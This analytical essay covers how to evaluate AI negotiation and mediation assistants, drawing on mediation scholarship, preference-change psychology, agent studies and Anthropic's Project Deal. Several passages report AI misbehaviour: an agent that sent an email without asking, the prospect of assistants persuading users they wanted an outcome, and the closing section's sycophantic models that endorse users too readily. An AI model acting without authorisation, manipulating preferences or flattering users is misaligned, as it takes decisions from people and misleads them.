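Self-determination is the fundamental principle in mediators' codes, but Welsh (2001) argues in *The Thinning Vision of Self-Determination in Court-Connected Mediation* that the term came to mean much less once courts adopted mediation. Early supporters expected the parties to do the talking, choose the standards that mattered, invent the options and decide whether to settle. In many court programmes, lawyers now do all of this except decide whether to settle, and the parties, like consumers, pick from options that other people wrote.

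Welsh thinks even this reduced role is not secure. Her main example is Noel and Rebecca Allen, who sued after a Texas police officer killed their 17-year-old son. They spent more than eight hours in mediation on a Saturday in July 1998. According to their lawyer, the mediator told them perhaps 40 times that they had "zero chance" and that the case would destroy their family. The mediator testified that he was obliged to point out the risks of trial. The Allens signed at about 6:45 p.m. and called their lawyer at about 11 p.m. to withdraw.

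Rebecca Allen told the judge that the Allens had settled "out of fear". In his written opinion, the judge agreed that mediators must not bully people, but he criticized the Allens most harshly, describing their attempt to withdraw as an apparent abuse of the trial process. A state court later held the settlement enforceable, although the Allens had not argued coercion there.

Welsh proposes that mediated settlements should not become binding until three days after signing, and that the parties should not be able to waive the delay. The Allens would have needed only about four hours of it. Mediators could still give blunt assessments, but more people would withdraw if a mediator had bullied them into signing. The rule would be easy to build into an AI mediator.

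A process can treat parties fairly while giving them little self-determination. *Making Deals in Court-Connected Mediation* (Welsh, 2001) concludes that a process in which lawyers do most of the talking, or the mediator eventually assesses the case, can still be procedurally just. A party may feel well represented and politely treated while deciding very little. Adri's users are in a similar position to Welsh's consumers, since they describe what they want and then vote on drafts the system has written. Under the older idea of self-determination, Ben should also be able to propose his own draft.

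### Regret at what an agent did without asking

An AI delegate can take away even the user's final choice. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, July 2026), 20 computer science undergraduates used OpenClaw, an agent that can read files and send messages, for five everyday tasks. In one task, the agent wrote an email to a professor and sent it from a test account without showing it to the student first.

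Students rated, on a five-point scale, how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting. The average was 4.65 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other tasks. They also trusted the agent least with the email, at 3.10. All 20 named the lack of a confirmation step as a concern, although most thought the email itself was adequate or good. One student accepted that the agent was following instructions to send it, but still wanted to review it first because "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context".

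Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret, meaning people regret that the agent acted without their authority, whatever the quality of its work. The study can't fully separate this regret from disappointment with the work, because students also rated the email the least successful of the five results. None of the tasks involved bargaining, but accepting an offer, like sending an email, reaches another person and is hard to undo.

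The results also suggest that a delegate shouldn't use the size of a deal alone to decide when to consult its client. Students were content to let the agent do the task with the highest stakes, checking which version of an assignment to submit, because they could verify its answer before acting on it. A client might want the same chance to check before a delegate accepts a small but irrevocable offer.

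### Fiss against settlement

All these views let the parties decide the terms. The legal scholar Fiss (1984), in *Against Settlement*, thought this was a mistake. He compared settlement to plea bargaining, in which a defendant may formally consent but in fact be coerced.

His argument about unequal resources has three parts. A poorer party may be unable to gather the information needed to predict what a court would do. They may need money so urgently that they accept less than a judgment would be worth, even allowing for the delay. They may also be unable to pay for a trial, in which case the other side can work out what the trial would have cost the poorer party and reduce its offer by that amount.

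This inequality affects the formulas for scoring settlements through the reservation value. When court was worth 35 points to each partner, the Nash product was highest if Ana took the lease and kept a fifth of the cash. Suppose she can't afford a lawyer, so court is worth only 20 points to her, and nothing else changes. The product for that deal is now (56 − 20) × (70 − 35) = 1,260, compared with (50 − 20) × (80 − 35) = 1,350 if she gives up all the cash. The assistant would therefore recommend that Ana give up the cash because she is poor, which also puts her instalments back up to 3,000. She might endorse the deal after careful thought, since it is still much better for her than court.

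Fiss also doubted that the person who consents always has the authority to do so. A union president may settle to protect their own position, and an insurer may accept terms its customer would have refused. In a class action, the person who speaks for thousands of others is usually self-appointed.

Children have even less say. Two parents may agree that their daughter will alternate weeks between homes 60 miles apart, approve of the plan on reflection and keep to it for years, while she spends long hours in a car. Some apparent joint gains come at the expense of outsiders. If Ana and Ben both do better by closing the bakery for the summer without paying the staff, their points will rise because the scoring leaves out the staff's losses.

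Fiss's broadest claim was that courts exist to interpret and enforce public values as well as to end quarrels. When the parties settle, no judge interprets or enforces those values. REDRESS has this limitation, because a discrimination complaint that ends in an apology produces no finding on whether there was discrimination. Cheap AI mediation could make the problem worse. For example, a letting company might use a possibly unlawful clause to keep part of its tenants' deposits. An assistant might get each tenant who complains most of their money back, and all of them might be delighted, but the company could go on using the clause against everyone else.

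There is evidence from Maine that people comply better with terms they agreed to, but Fiss suggested that this may be only because settlements require less of defendants.

### Courts are unequal too

Fiss conceded that a rich party has advantages in court as well. He answered that a judge can ask questions, call witnesses and invite outside groups to take part, though he expected these measures to help only a little. In his view, the important difference was that courts at least try to resist inequalities that bargaining accepts. *The Public Value of Settlement*, Issacharoff and Klonoff's reply to Fiss, cites Marc Galanter's 1974 article on why the "haves" come out ahead. Galanter argued that landlords, insurers and others who are often in court have lasting advantages over people who go only once.

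Cost is a stronger objection. Without a settlement, someone with a $300 claim and no lawyer will often give up, which secures neither justice nor a ruling. Ana and Ben's dispute also resembles the quarrel between neighbours that Fiss accused his opponents of treating as typical, and little public value is at stake in who gets their lease. His argument is much more convincing for discrimination claims, or for any dispute in which hundreds of people have the same complaint against one side.

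Fiss rejected the idea of settling only ordinary disputes and sending the rest to court, because the features that make a settlement suspect, such as one party's poverty, can occur in any type of case and are hard to spot beforehand. An AI assistant could spot some of them by asking whether a party needs the money this month, or whether the terms affect a child. It could also make the parties more equally informed. *Do You Believe in Magic?* (Welsh, 2017) suggests online tools that inform parties before mediation and give them time to reflect. But even if the assistant told Ana what a court would probably award her, she would still have to pay for the lawyer she needs to get it.

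### What an evaluator would measure

Someone who cares about process would start with the record of the conversation. It can show how often the assistant repeated a warning, whether it corrected its summary when Ben objected, and whether a delegate accepted anything its client had not authorised. Ratings of fairness and respect would also help, and negotiation researchers already use a questionnaire, the Subjective Value Inventory, that includes a scale for the process. These measures apply equally to disputes that don't settle. They could also expose a mediator who harangued Ana into terms she came to like and kept without trouble. Neither her approval nor her payments would reveal the haranguing.

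A transformative mediator would ask each partner whether they now felt able to decide for themselves and whether the other had acknowledged their point of view. Ana and Ben might answer yes to both questions even if they left without a deal, and no measure of the settlement would capture that.

To test whether an assistant's terms are just, an evaluator could give it the same dispute twice and change only how much money one party has. If Ana's recommended share falls when her savings do, the assistant is giving her worse terms because she has less money. The evaluator would also compare the terms with what a court would probably order, and list who else they affect. For the bakery that means asking the staff, and for a custody agreement it may mean having someone independent talk to the child. Across many cases, the evaluator could count how often the same company settles the same complaint,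 and refer the question to a regulator or a lawyer who could take it to court.

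## Do people's stated priorities stay the same through a negotiation?

The 130-point deal gives Ben 80 points based on the priorities he told the assistant before he and Ana began to bargain. If he would divide his 100 points the same way afterwards, that score is a fair forecast of whether he will endorse the deal, at least on the issues the points cover. Otherwise, a deal can score well and still disappoint him, even if the list of issues was complete. Benchmarks such as AgenticPay can't test whether priorities change, because the researchers fix each simulated party's priorities for the whole negotiation.

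### 164 sellers and a basketball jersey

Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, asked people for their priorities before and after a dispute, although their main aim was to compare mediators. They recruited 164 people in the United States to play an online shopkeeper who had sold a basketball jersey. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the buyer, who wanted the jersey for a sick nephew and believed the shop had sent the wrong one. The shopkeeper thought the buyer had misread the listing, and each had posted a nasty review of the other. The scenario comes from *KODIS* (Hale, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025), a collection of simulated disputes between people in more than 75 countries.

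Before the dispute, each seller spread 100 points over four aims. The AI buyer's points were always the averages for buyers in KODIS.

| Issue | Seller wants | Average points | Buyer wants | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | To refuse it | 38.9 | To get it | 57 |
| Buyer's review | Removed | 30.3 | Kept | 14 |
| Seller's review | Kept | 15.7 | Removed | 16 |
| Apology | To receive one | 15.1 | To receive one | 13 |

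Each party's score is a weighted utility, as in the bakery. A partial refund earns half the points on that issue, and both sides score zero if either walks away. If an average seller gives a full refund and gets everything else, including an apology, the seller scores about 61 and the buyer 57, for a total of 118. If the seller refused the refund and still got everything else, the total would fall to 100, with the buyer scoring zero.

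Hale and Gratch also measured how much room each dispute had for such trades. Their integrative potential is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two sides' points, which is a measure of how alike two lists of numbers are:

*IP = 1 − (B · S) / (|B| |S|)*

*B* and *S* are the buyer's and seller's points, *B · S* is the sum of their products issue by issue, and |*B*| is the square root of the sum of the squares of *B*. The potential is 0 when the two sides' priorities are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. With the AI buyer, a seller with the average points has a potential of about 0.08, and a seller who cares only about removing the buyer's review has 0.77. Ana and Ben's original points give 0.18.

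The sellers had an AI mediator, a human mediator or none. The human mediators were 50 other recruits with no particular training. For the AI mediator, a small OpenAI model read each message and rated the need to step in from 1 to 10. If the rating was above 7, a larger model wrote a message. Both kinds of mediator could see both sides' points. After eight messages, either side could propose a final deal or walk away.

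One side walked away in 47% of the disputes with an AI mediator, 58% of those with a human mediator and 54% of those with none. These differences could easily be due to chance (p = .53). All three rates are far higher than the roughly 18% that Hale and colleagues found among human pairs, even though walking away now cost the sellers their whole bonus.

The AI mediator seemed to help more than the human mediators when the two sides' priorities differed a lot. In those disputes the parties scored more joint points with the AI, but the effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = .056). The effect was significant for sellers' own scores (p = .04) but not for buyers' (p = .16). The AI's suggestions were plausibly responsible, since it proposed a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. But because a walk-away scores zero, the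 extra points could also have come partly from fewer walk-aways.

All these joint points depend on the priorities the sellers stated before the dispute. When Hale and Gratch asked the sellers to restate their priorities afterward, the average rank correlation between the two answers was .58.

### How large a change is .58?

A rank correlation compares two orderings. It is 1 if they are the same, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. With four issues and no ties, the formula is

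*ρ = 1 − (d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + d₄²) / 10*

where each *d* is the number of places an issue has moved. A seller who swaps two neighbouring issues scores .8. One who swaps the top two and also the bottom two scores .6, so .58 is about what we would see if every seller did that. An average can hide a very different pattern, though. It would also be .58 if three-quarters of the sellers kept exactly the same order and the rest came close to reversing theirs.

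Some of the changes in ranking may mean very little. The sellers' two least important aims were less than a point apart on average, so many sellers probably had no firm view about which came third. Swapping those two would lower a seller's correlation to .8 without any real change of mind.

Memory could also have affected the later answers. When KODIS participants entered their points, they read that they would "be asked about these later", and the later ranking was partly a check that they had paid attention. If sellers in the new experiment took the later question as the same kind of check, some were trying to remember their first answer rather than give a fresh one. Forgetting would then look like a change of priorities, and a seller with a good memory might repeat an answer they no longer believed. The bonus could have distorted the first answers too, because it depended on how many of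 their own points sellers won. This gave them a reason to put points on whatever they expected to win.

The best way to measure this noise is to ask twice before anyone negotiates. The sellers entered their points a second time when they moved from the survey to the chat platform, but Hale and Gratch don't report how well the two entries matched. Even a close match might only show that people copied their first answer.

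*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a paper on the human ratings that developers use to train language models, suggests how to tell kinds of inconsistency apart. If people answer the same question differently at different times, they may have no real opinion on it. If their answers change with the wording, they are probably forming the preference as they answer. If their answers change with the order of the options, they may have misread the task or stopped paying attention. Before Ben speaks to Ana, an assistant could ask him on two different days to divide his points, and once ask which item he would give up last. If those answers disagree, the negotiation did not cause the inconsistency.

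Random error may not fully explain why people's expressed preferences are inconsistent. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) examined experiments in which people both chose between options and put a value on them, and tested whether stable preferences plus random error could account for the mismatches. The choices looked largely consistent with stable preferences when the test used only the population's average preference, but often did not when it also used each person's own stated valuation. The experiments were not about negotiation, but the result is a problem for an assistant, which has to predict what one particular person will want.

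The most defensible reason for priorities to change is that a party learns something. A seller may begin by caring most about the refund and discover, while arguing, that the bad review will cost far more than $75 in lost sales. Other priorities may only seem new, as when a seller has cared about the deadline all along but doesn't mention it until asked. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) covers sales of internet domain names, and its interviews brought out many concerns besides the price. Of 152 interviews, 95 touched on who would handle the transfer, 83 on how the buyer would pay and 81 on the deadline.

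### People come to want what they choose

The least flattering explanation for a change in priorities is that people justify the outcome by deciding that whatever they got was what mattered. There is good experimental evidence that people do this, and that they start before the decision is final.

Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004), in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, asked 80 students to rate features of a job, such as the salary and the commute, and how much each mattered. The students then read two offers, one with a short commute and a private office, and the other with better pay and more holiday. To influence the choice, the researchers randomly placed one job in a lively part of town and the other in a dull one. Most students chose the job in the lively area. When they rated the features again, they found the chosen job's good features more attractive and,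 in most cases, more important than before, although a lively neighbourhood has no bearing on how much a private office is worth.

In a second experiment, the researchers left out the location and told another 80 students to hold off deciding, because a takeover might eliminate one of the jobs. Students who later chose the better-paid job shifted their ratings in its favour while they waited. The shift among the other students was smaller and became clear only after they had chosen. So if an assistant asks Ben for his points halfway through, when he is leaning towards a draft, he may already have shifted them in that draft's favour.

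Psychologists have argued about whether such shifts are real. Someone who rates holidays in Lisbon and Oslo equally and then picks Lisbon may have slightly preferred it all along, so a higher rating for Lisbon next time may only reveal that preference. In 2010, Chen and Risen showed that this problem could account for most or all of the effect in the standard experiment. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, pooled 43 studies that had corrected for it, with 2,191 participants in total. They still found that choosing changed preferences by about 0.4 of a standard deviation, a modest effect but enough to reorder issues that were close to begin with.

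In *Dynamic Valuation*, Curhan, Neale and Ross (2004) found something similar in face-to-face bargaining. Pairs playing a student and a financial aid officer exchanged proposals for the terms of a loan. Participants came to like the proposals they had made or accepted more than they had before. Rating the proposals in advance and having a short discussion before the first offers affected how much their views changed, how often they reached agreement and, according to an earlier version of the paper, how satisfied they were afterwards.

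These participants rated whole proposals, which is different from dividing points among issues. If Ben likes a package more after suggesting it himself, but the points he gives each issue stay the same, his point total for the package won't show the change.

Talking to an assistant may also shift priorities before bargaining starts. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Bergen and Kraus (2026) found that issues became slightly more important to people who had prepared with an AI and less important to those who had prepared with a human mediator.

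### Offers that lose their appeal

Curhan and colleagues also expected people to think less of a proposal once the other side had made it, an effect psychologists call reactive devaluation. The classic example is an arms-reduction proposal that Americans judged differently depending on whether it was attributed to Gorbachev or Reagan. In Curhan's study, the financial aid officers showed the effect but the students did not.

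The effect also appears among people with a stake in the dispute. Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, found that Israeli Jews rated a real Israeli peace plan lower when they thought Palestinians had written it. In a second study, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both rated a Palestinian plan lower when the researchers attributed it to the other side.

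Ben could react the same way if Ana offered to put up a plaque with his name on the shop wall. He might have been delighted with the plaque an hour earlier, but now wonder why she gave in so easily. An AI mediator can avoid some of this by making the proposal itself. It should then keep Ana's vote from Ben until he has cast his own, because learning that she has accepted could put him off as much as an offer from her would.

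But suspicion of an opponent's offer can be sensible. *Preferring balanced vs. advantageous peace agreements* (2010) points out that when people are unsure what a proposal is worth, the other side's support for it is useful information. If Ana readily accepts instalments of 3,000 a month, Ben should ask how she plans to pay them. He has less reason to be suspicious of the plaque, because he knows what it is worth to him no matter who suggests it.

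Some devaluation has more to do with pride than with information. Ward, Atkins and colleagues (2011), in *Affirming The Self To Promote Agreement With Another*, studied how people reacted to concessions from a professor. Participants tended to disparage the concession they received compared with one they had not been offered. Those who had first reflected on a value important to them did this less. That reflection gave them no new information about the concession, so at least part of the devaluation had little to do with the concession's merits.

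Earlier offers can also change how people value later ones. *Endogenous Preferences in Multi-Issue Bargaining* attributes many missed joint gains to the endowment effect, the tendency to value something more once it feels like one's own. If the assistant's first draft gives Ben the bakery's name, he may start to think of the name as his. A later draft that replaces it with more cash would then feel like a loss, even if he would have preferred the cash had he seen that draft first.

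### The bakery deal rescored

Suppose the assistant asks Ben to divide his points again two weeks after he signs the 130-point deal. He originally put 20 on the lease, 50 on the cash and 30 on the name. He now puts 45 on the lease, 35 on the cash and 20 on the name. Ana's points have not changed.

| Deal | Ana | Ben, first points | Ben, later points | Total, first points | Total, later points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
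| Every issue split evenly | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Ana: lease. Ben: cash and name | 50 | 80 | 55 | 130 | 105 |
| Ana: lease and a fifth of the cash. Ben: the rest | 56 | 70 | 48 | 126 | 104 |
| Ana: lease and name. Ben: cash | 70 | 50 | 35 | 120 | 105 |

The deal he signed now gives him 55 points instead of 80, and its advantage over the even split falls from 30 points to 5. The partners could gain a lot by trading when they wanted different things. Now both put the lease first and the cash second, and the integrative potential has dropped from 0.18 to less than 0.01.

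The assistant may still have chosen the right deal. By Ben's later points, no other division of the three items would give him more than 55 without leaving Ana with fewer than 50. He has reason to be less pleased with the deal, but Ana wouldn't accept any deal he would prefer.

The deal that gave Ana a fifth of the cash had the highest Nash product on the first points, and both partners should have been willing to give up the even split for it. On the later points, it leaves Ben with 48, less than the even split would have given him. If an assistant had talked him into that exchange, he would now have good reason to regret it.

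Ben's priorities changed more than the typical seller's, since the rank correlation between his two answers is −.5. But the correlation is a poor guide to how much a deal's score will change. Ben's score falls only when points move from what he received to what he gave up. If he had only swapped the cash and the name, putting 30 on the cash and 50 on the name, the correlation would have been .5, but he would still have 80 points because the deal gives him both. If he had instead put 31 on the lease, 36 on the cash and 33 on the name, his ranking would have stayed the same and the correlation would have been 1, but the deal would have given him only 69 points.

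Ben now values the cash and the name less, although those are what he got. Justifying the settlement after the fact would have made him value them more, so the change must have another cause. He may have learned something about the lease, such as that the landlord would have allowed a flat upstairs. He may also want the lease more because Ana was so pleased to get it.

Noise in clients' answers can also make average scores fall after signing, even if nobody has changed their mind. An assistant that searches for the highest score will tend to pick deals whose scores are too high because of errors in the points. Suppose that in Ben's settled view the cash and the name are together worth 70 points, but his answers vary by ten points either way. If he happens to say 80, the assistant is more likely to choose a deal that gives him both, and his next answer will probably be lower. An evaluator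 who wants to know how much of the fall comes from clients changing their minds therefore needs two sets of points from before the negotiation as well as one from after it.

### Whose priorities, and from when?

Evaluators who judge a settlement by stated interests have good reason to use Ben's first points. He gave them before seeing any offer, so no offer could have swayed him. Using the first points also gives every assistant the same target. If evaluators used later points, a developer could raise an assistant's score by training it to persuade people that they had wanted the outcome all along.

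But this approach was appealing because it takes people at their word, and that should include Ben's second answer. If he changes his points after reading the accounts, an assistant that keeps drafting from the old ones no longer serves the interests he states. The sensible compromise is to draft from his latest points and keep the first set, along with his reasons for any change, for judging the assistant's work.

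On the endorsement view, how much Ben's later points count depends on why they changed. Like the philosophers who define a person's good by informed desires, its supporters would give most weight to priorities he still holds once he has the facts. His later points count if he values the lease more because he has found out about the flat upstairs, but they count for less if he wants it only because Ana does, at least until he has had time to cool off. The assistant can't distinguish these cases from the numbers alone, so it has to ask him what changed.

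Someone interested in whether the settlement lasts would look at what Ben wants while the payments are coming in, because that affects whether he challenges the deal. The deal is worth 55 points to him, still well ahead of the 35 he expects from court. If he came to value the lease at 70, the cash at 20 and the name at 10, the deal would be worth only 30 to him, and he might start looking for a way out. On this view, it doesn't matter whether he reached his new priorities through careful thought or by talking himself into them, because even if he has only persuaded himself that he never wanted the lease, he is unlikely to go to court for it.

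Supporters of self-determination would not treat either set as final. They would want Ben to be able to change his points at any time before the deal became binding, and to see a new draft when he did. A transformative mediator might even welcome a change. If Ben cared less about owning the bakery's name after Ana acknowledged that the bakery had been his idea, the mediator would consider the conversation successful.

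Critics who care about just terms would give these numbers less weight, because they don't show how much of the business Ben built. He may have put 50 points on the cash because his rent was overdue, and only 35 two weeks later because a friend had lent him the money.

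## What acceptance and satisfaction at signing show

On the evening Ana and Ben signed the 130-point deal, the platform surveyed them and both gave high marks. Most companies that sell AI negotiation assistants will have far more of these ratings than any other evidence, because a survey costs almost nothing and clients answer it before they lose touch with the company. Research on human negotiators gives some support for treating high ratings as a sign of a good settlement, since people's feelings about a negotiation predict several things that its terms do not.

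### What contented negotiators are content with

In *What do people value when they negotiate?*, Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu (2006) first asked 103 students, members of the public and negotiation practitioners what had mattered to them in recent negotiations. Half never mentioned the tangible terms. The researchers grouped the answers into 20 categories, then had negotiation scholars sort examples into piles. The researchers used these piles to derive the four parts of the Subjective Value Inventory, a questionnaire with four questions on each part.

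| Feelings about | What this covers | What Ben might answer at signing |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome | Whether the terms are good, and whether he "won" | High, because he got the cash and the name |
| Himself | Saving face, doing the right thing | Lower, if he is already uneasy about the founding |
| The process | Whether the other side listened, whether it was fair | High, if the session was friendly |
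| The relationship | Trust, and a basis for future dealings | Middling, because the partners are splitting up |

The inventory is much better than a single question about satisfaction, because a low score on one part suggests where to look for the problem. It might lead an assistant to the missing acknowledgement, but it has no question about whether Ana can afford 3,000 a month.

Curhan and colleagues tested the inventory on 104 business students at MIT, who negotiated the sale of recycling equipment in an exercise scored in points. The correlation between how the students felt about their outcome and how many points they won was only .25, so points accounted for about 6% of the variation in those feelings. Their feelings about themselves, the process and the relationship were not significantly correlated with points.

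Weeks later, the students rated their earlier opponents as possible teammates for another exercise that would count towards their grades. Students who had felt better about the negotiation were keener to team up with their opponents. The points they had won made no difference.

The best evidence for taking satisfaction seriously comes from real job negotiations. In *Getting Off on the Right Foot*, Curhan, Elfenbein and Kilduff (2009) surveyed people about the negotiation over their job offer, then surveyed them again a year later. Those who had felt better about the negotiation were more satisfied with their pay and their job, and were less inclined to leave. The economic value of what they had negotiated had no apparent effect on any of these.

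Good feelings after one negotiation can also be worth money in the next. In *The objective value of subjective value*, Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft (2010) ran a laboratory experiment with two rounds of bargaining. Negotiators who felt better after round one did better in round two, both individually and jointly, even after controlling for how well they had done in round one.

One weakness of the job study is that it used feelings about the negotiation to predict later feelings about the job, and a cheerful person may report good feelings about both. A considerate employer would also make both the negotiation and the job pleasant, without the first causing the second. That hardly matters to someone deciding whether to take the job, because if a pleasant negotiation is a sign of a considerate employer, the good feeling gives them information that the salary doesn't.

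Ben's feelings about Ana could be informative in the same way. If he came away trusting her, he may have noticed something about how she deals with people, which matters because he will depend on her until the last instalment. His feeling of having won is a much poorer guide to how good the terms are. In both cases he is judging the person he negotiated with, and those judgements are less reliable when an AI assistant can influence his mood.

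### What the party could have had instead

How much a signature shows depends on what would have happened if the party had refused. If Ana signs because the alternative is court, she has shown only that she thinks the deal is better than court. If she gives up a binding agreement for a new one, she has shown more, because she could have refused and still had the first.

*LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* tested people in that stronger position. Pairs of people, 344 in all, negotiated the sale of an internet domain name by a geography teacher, who had bought it by mistake, to a small-business owner. In randomly chosen pairs that reached a deal, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then interviewed each side privately and proposed revised terms. Either side could veto them, as in Raiffa's post-settlement procedure.

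These participants adopted the revised terms 87% of the time. They also rated their final agreement 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale than people in pairs without this help. The AI rarely changed the price. It mostly added other terms, which people's own agreements almost never contained.

Earlier software did far worse at this. In a 2016 study the paper describes, only 21 of 163 pairs with inefficient agreements improved them. One likely reason is that such programs calculated their suggestions from preferences people had entered before negotiating. In a 1997 study, participants said their preferences had since shifted and the suggestions no longer appealed to them. After people had made the deal, GPT-4.1 asked them what they wanted.

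The paper infers from the 87% acceptance rate that the AI routinely found terms that left at least one side better off and neither worse off. That is the natural reading, and participants had reason to choose carefully because their bonus depended on how good the final agreement was for them. Still, some may have accepted because a neutral expert seemed to be recommending the terms. The 0.74-point difference in satisfaction is harder to interpret because the comparison pairs had neither an interview nor a second look at their deal. Some of the higher satisfaction could have come from being asked what they cared about.

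### Project Deal: a worse agent and the same ratings

In the domain-name experiment, people read the terms before accepting them. In Anthropic's Project Deal, the employee market of December 2025, people rated deals that an AI delegate had already closed for them.

Anthropic secretly ran the market four times at once, with the same 69 employees and the same belongings. In two of the markets, every employee's agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. The 186 deals that people carried out came from one of the all-Opus markets. Anthropic showed the employees their results from all four markets and asked for their opinions before revealing which market those deals came from or how the markets differed.

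The *p* values below give the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of model made no difference.

| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | .001 |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | .030 |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | .015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | .378 |
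| Fairness of a deal, where 4 is even-handed | 4.05 against 4.06 | not given |
| People who ranked their Opus results higher | 17 of 28 | .345 |

The median item cost $12, so the better agent was worth about a fifth of the price on each deal. The gap could be larger in single cases, as when a Haiku agent sold a broken folding bike for $38 and an Opus agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. Employees also couldn't make up for a weaker agent by telling it to bargain aggressively, which had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set.

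Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker agent did not notice their disadvantage, and warns that people disadvantaged this way in real markets might not realise it either. The fairness ratings fit this conclusion, since a seller who gets $38 for a broken bike has no reason to call the deal unfair unless someone mentions the $65. However, the average could also be near 4 if some deals seemed unfair to the buyer and as many seemed unfair to the seller.

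The ranking is weaker evidence than it looks. Only 28 people had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, and 20 of them would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be significant at the usual threshold. The comparison could easily have missed a modest preference for the better agent. The 11 people who preferred their Haiku results weren't necessarily mistaken, because they also bought and sold different things in the two markets. Someone might sensibly prefer a market where they paid $3 too much for a book they wanted over one where they didn't get it.

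Prices therefore leave out some of what people care about, and people's satisfaction ratings don't reflect everything they lost. Neither measure would have revealed the problem with the duplicate snowboard. The price may have been fair, and the agent had matched the buyer's taste so closely that Anthropic found it "a bit uncanny".

The participants were volunteers from Anthropic, which made the agents and gave each participant $100 to spend. They were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. Customers spending their own money might be less satisfied.

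### Preferring the assistant that helps less

People can also misjudge which kind of assistant serves them best. Zhu and colleagues had 243 people play a trading game in groups of three. Everyone started with ten chips in each of four colours, and most colours were worth different amounts to different players, so players could gain by swapping. Each group played three times, once with an adviser available, once with a coach and once with a delegate. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash powered all three.

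Afterwards, the players said which they would want if they played again. The last column gives each group's average gain as a share of the largest gain possible.

| Assistant | Would choose it | Average group gain |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44% | 54% |
| Coach | 15% | 56% |
| Delegate | 19% | 62% |
| None | 21% | 54% |

So the most popular assistant was no more useful than having none. Players with an adviser often ignored it. When they asked for a recommended trade, they changed it 29% of the time, more often making it smaller than larger. Only about 30% of players with a coach revised their offer after getting its comments. Players who asked the delegate for help could not reject the model's move.

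The delegate's advantage is uncertain. It was significant (*p* = .033) until Zhu and colleagues corrected for testing three assistants (*p* = .10). The figure for groups without AI also comes from an earlier study. The time limit favoured the delegate too, because players had 60 seconds for each turn, the model took more than 10 seconds to respond, and anyone using the adviser or the coach then had to read its response.

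The players were not necessarily wrong to prefer the adviser. One liked it because "I still have full control", which supporters of self-determination would count as a benefit in itself. The researchers had also assigned the value of every chip, so an override could rarely serve an interest that the model had no information about. Ben might override an adviser's draft to serve such an interest, for example by adding the sentence about who founded the bakery.

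The result shows that a developer can't find out which assistant gets the best terms by asking users which one they like. Zhu and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a delegate prepares a trade and holds it briefly so the user can veto it. This would preserve some control, though a user who feels obliged to check every trade might as well have an adviser.

### Predicting the figure that people will accept

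Another way to use acceptance as a standard is to check whether an AI proposes the terms that real parties agreed to. The mediator Bruce Greig (2025) describes trying this with 12 anonymised commercial disputes in *AI can now resolve commercial disputes. Is the world ready?* He used a series of prompts to have a language model summarise each dispute, list the possible outcomes at trial, estimate their probabilities, calculate an expected value and suggest a settlement. In all 12 cases, the model's figure was within 10% of the actual settlement.

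Greig calls this extraordinary, since the parties had needed months of negotiation and hours of mediation to reach their figures. But it took careful work on the prompts, and if Greig adjusted them while checking results against the same 12 disputes, they may suit those disputes better than new ones. A fairer test would fix the prompts before trying them on new cases, and would compare the results with a simple rule, such as splitting the difference between the two sides' last offers. That rule would have done badly in the broken-lease case from the Program on Negotiation's guide, where the midpoint between the two sides' figures was $335,000 and they settled at $270,000, so a model that consistently beats it has some skill.

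Even a perfect score would show only that the model can predict what people accept. Suppose a builder has a claim worth 100,000 after allowing for the risk of losing at trial, but settles for 60,000 because he has to pay wages on Friday. A model that proposes 63,000 is within 5% of the real settlement and counts as a success. A model that proposes 95,000 is off by 58%, although the builder would probably endorse that figure much more readily after some thought. An assistant developed to match past settlements will learn to propose less for people who are short of money, just as the Nash product gave Ana less when she couldn't afford a lawyer.

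A single figure also leaves out much of what can make an agreement worth less than it appears. For example, the parties may have settled at 60,000, payable over three years by a company that failed in the second. Because all 12 disputes had settled, the test couldn't show whether the model would recognise a case that should go to trial.

Greig doubts that parties would currently accept such a figure. In Greig's experience, long negotiations work partly because people come to believe that the offer on the table late at night is the best they will see. An AI that produces a number in a minute doesn't convince them of that. Greig's experimental service, Claudius ADR, therefore shows the parties a short summary, then a more sophisticated analysis, and so on, to build their confidence before it offers to propose a figure. This helps them make an informed choice if the analysis is sound, but if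 it is only impressive, they may accept a poor figure for the same reasons they would have accepted a good one.

### Flattery

An assistant can also produce approval without improving the terms at all. The simplest way is to tell people that they are right.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 language models with human advisers. The models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum in which readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of these posts.

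The researchers asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds of chat. Some got a version that affirmed them about as often as commercial models did, and others got one that affirmed them less. People who had talked to the more affirming version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or do anything else to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

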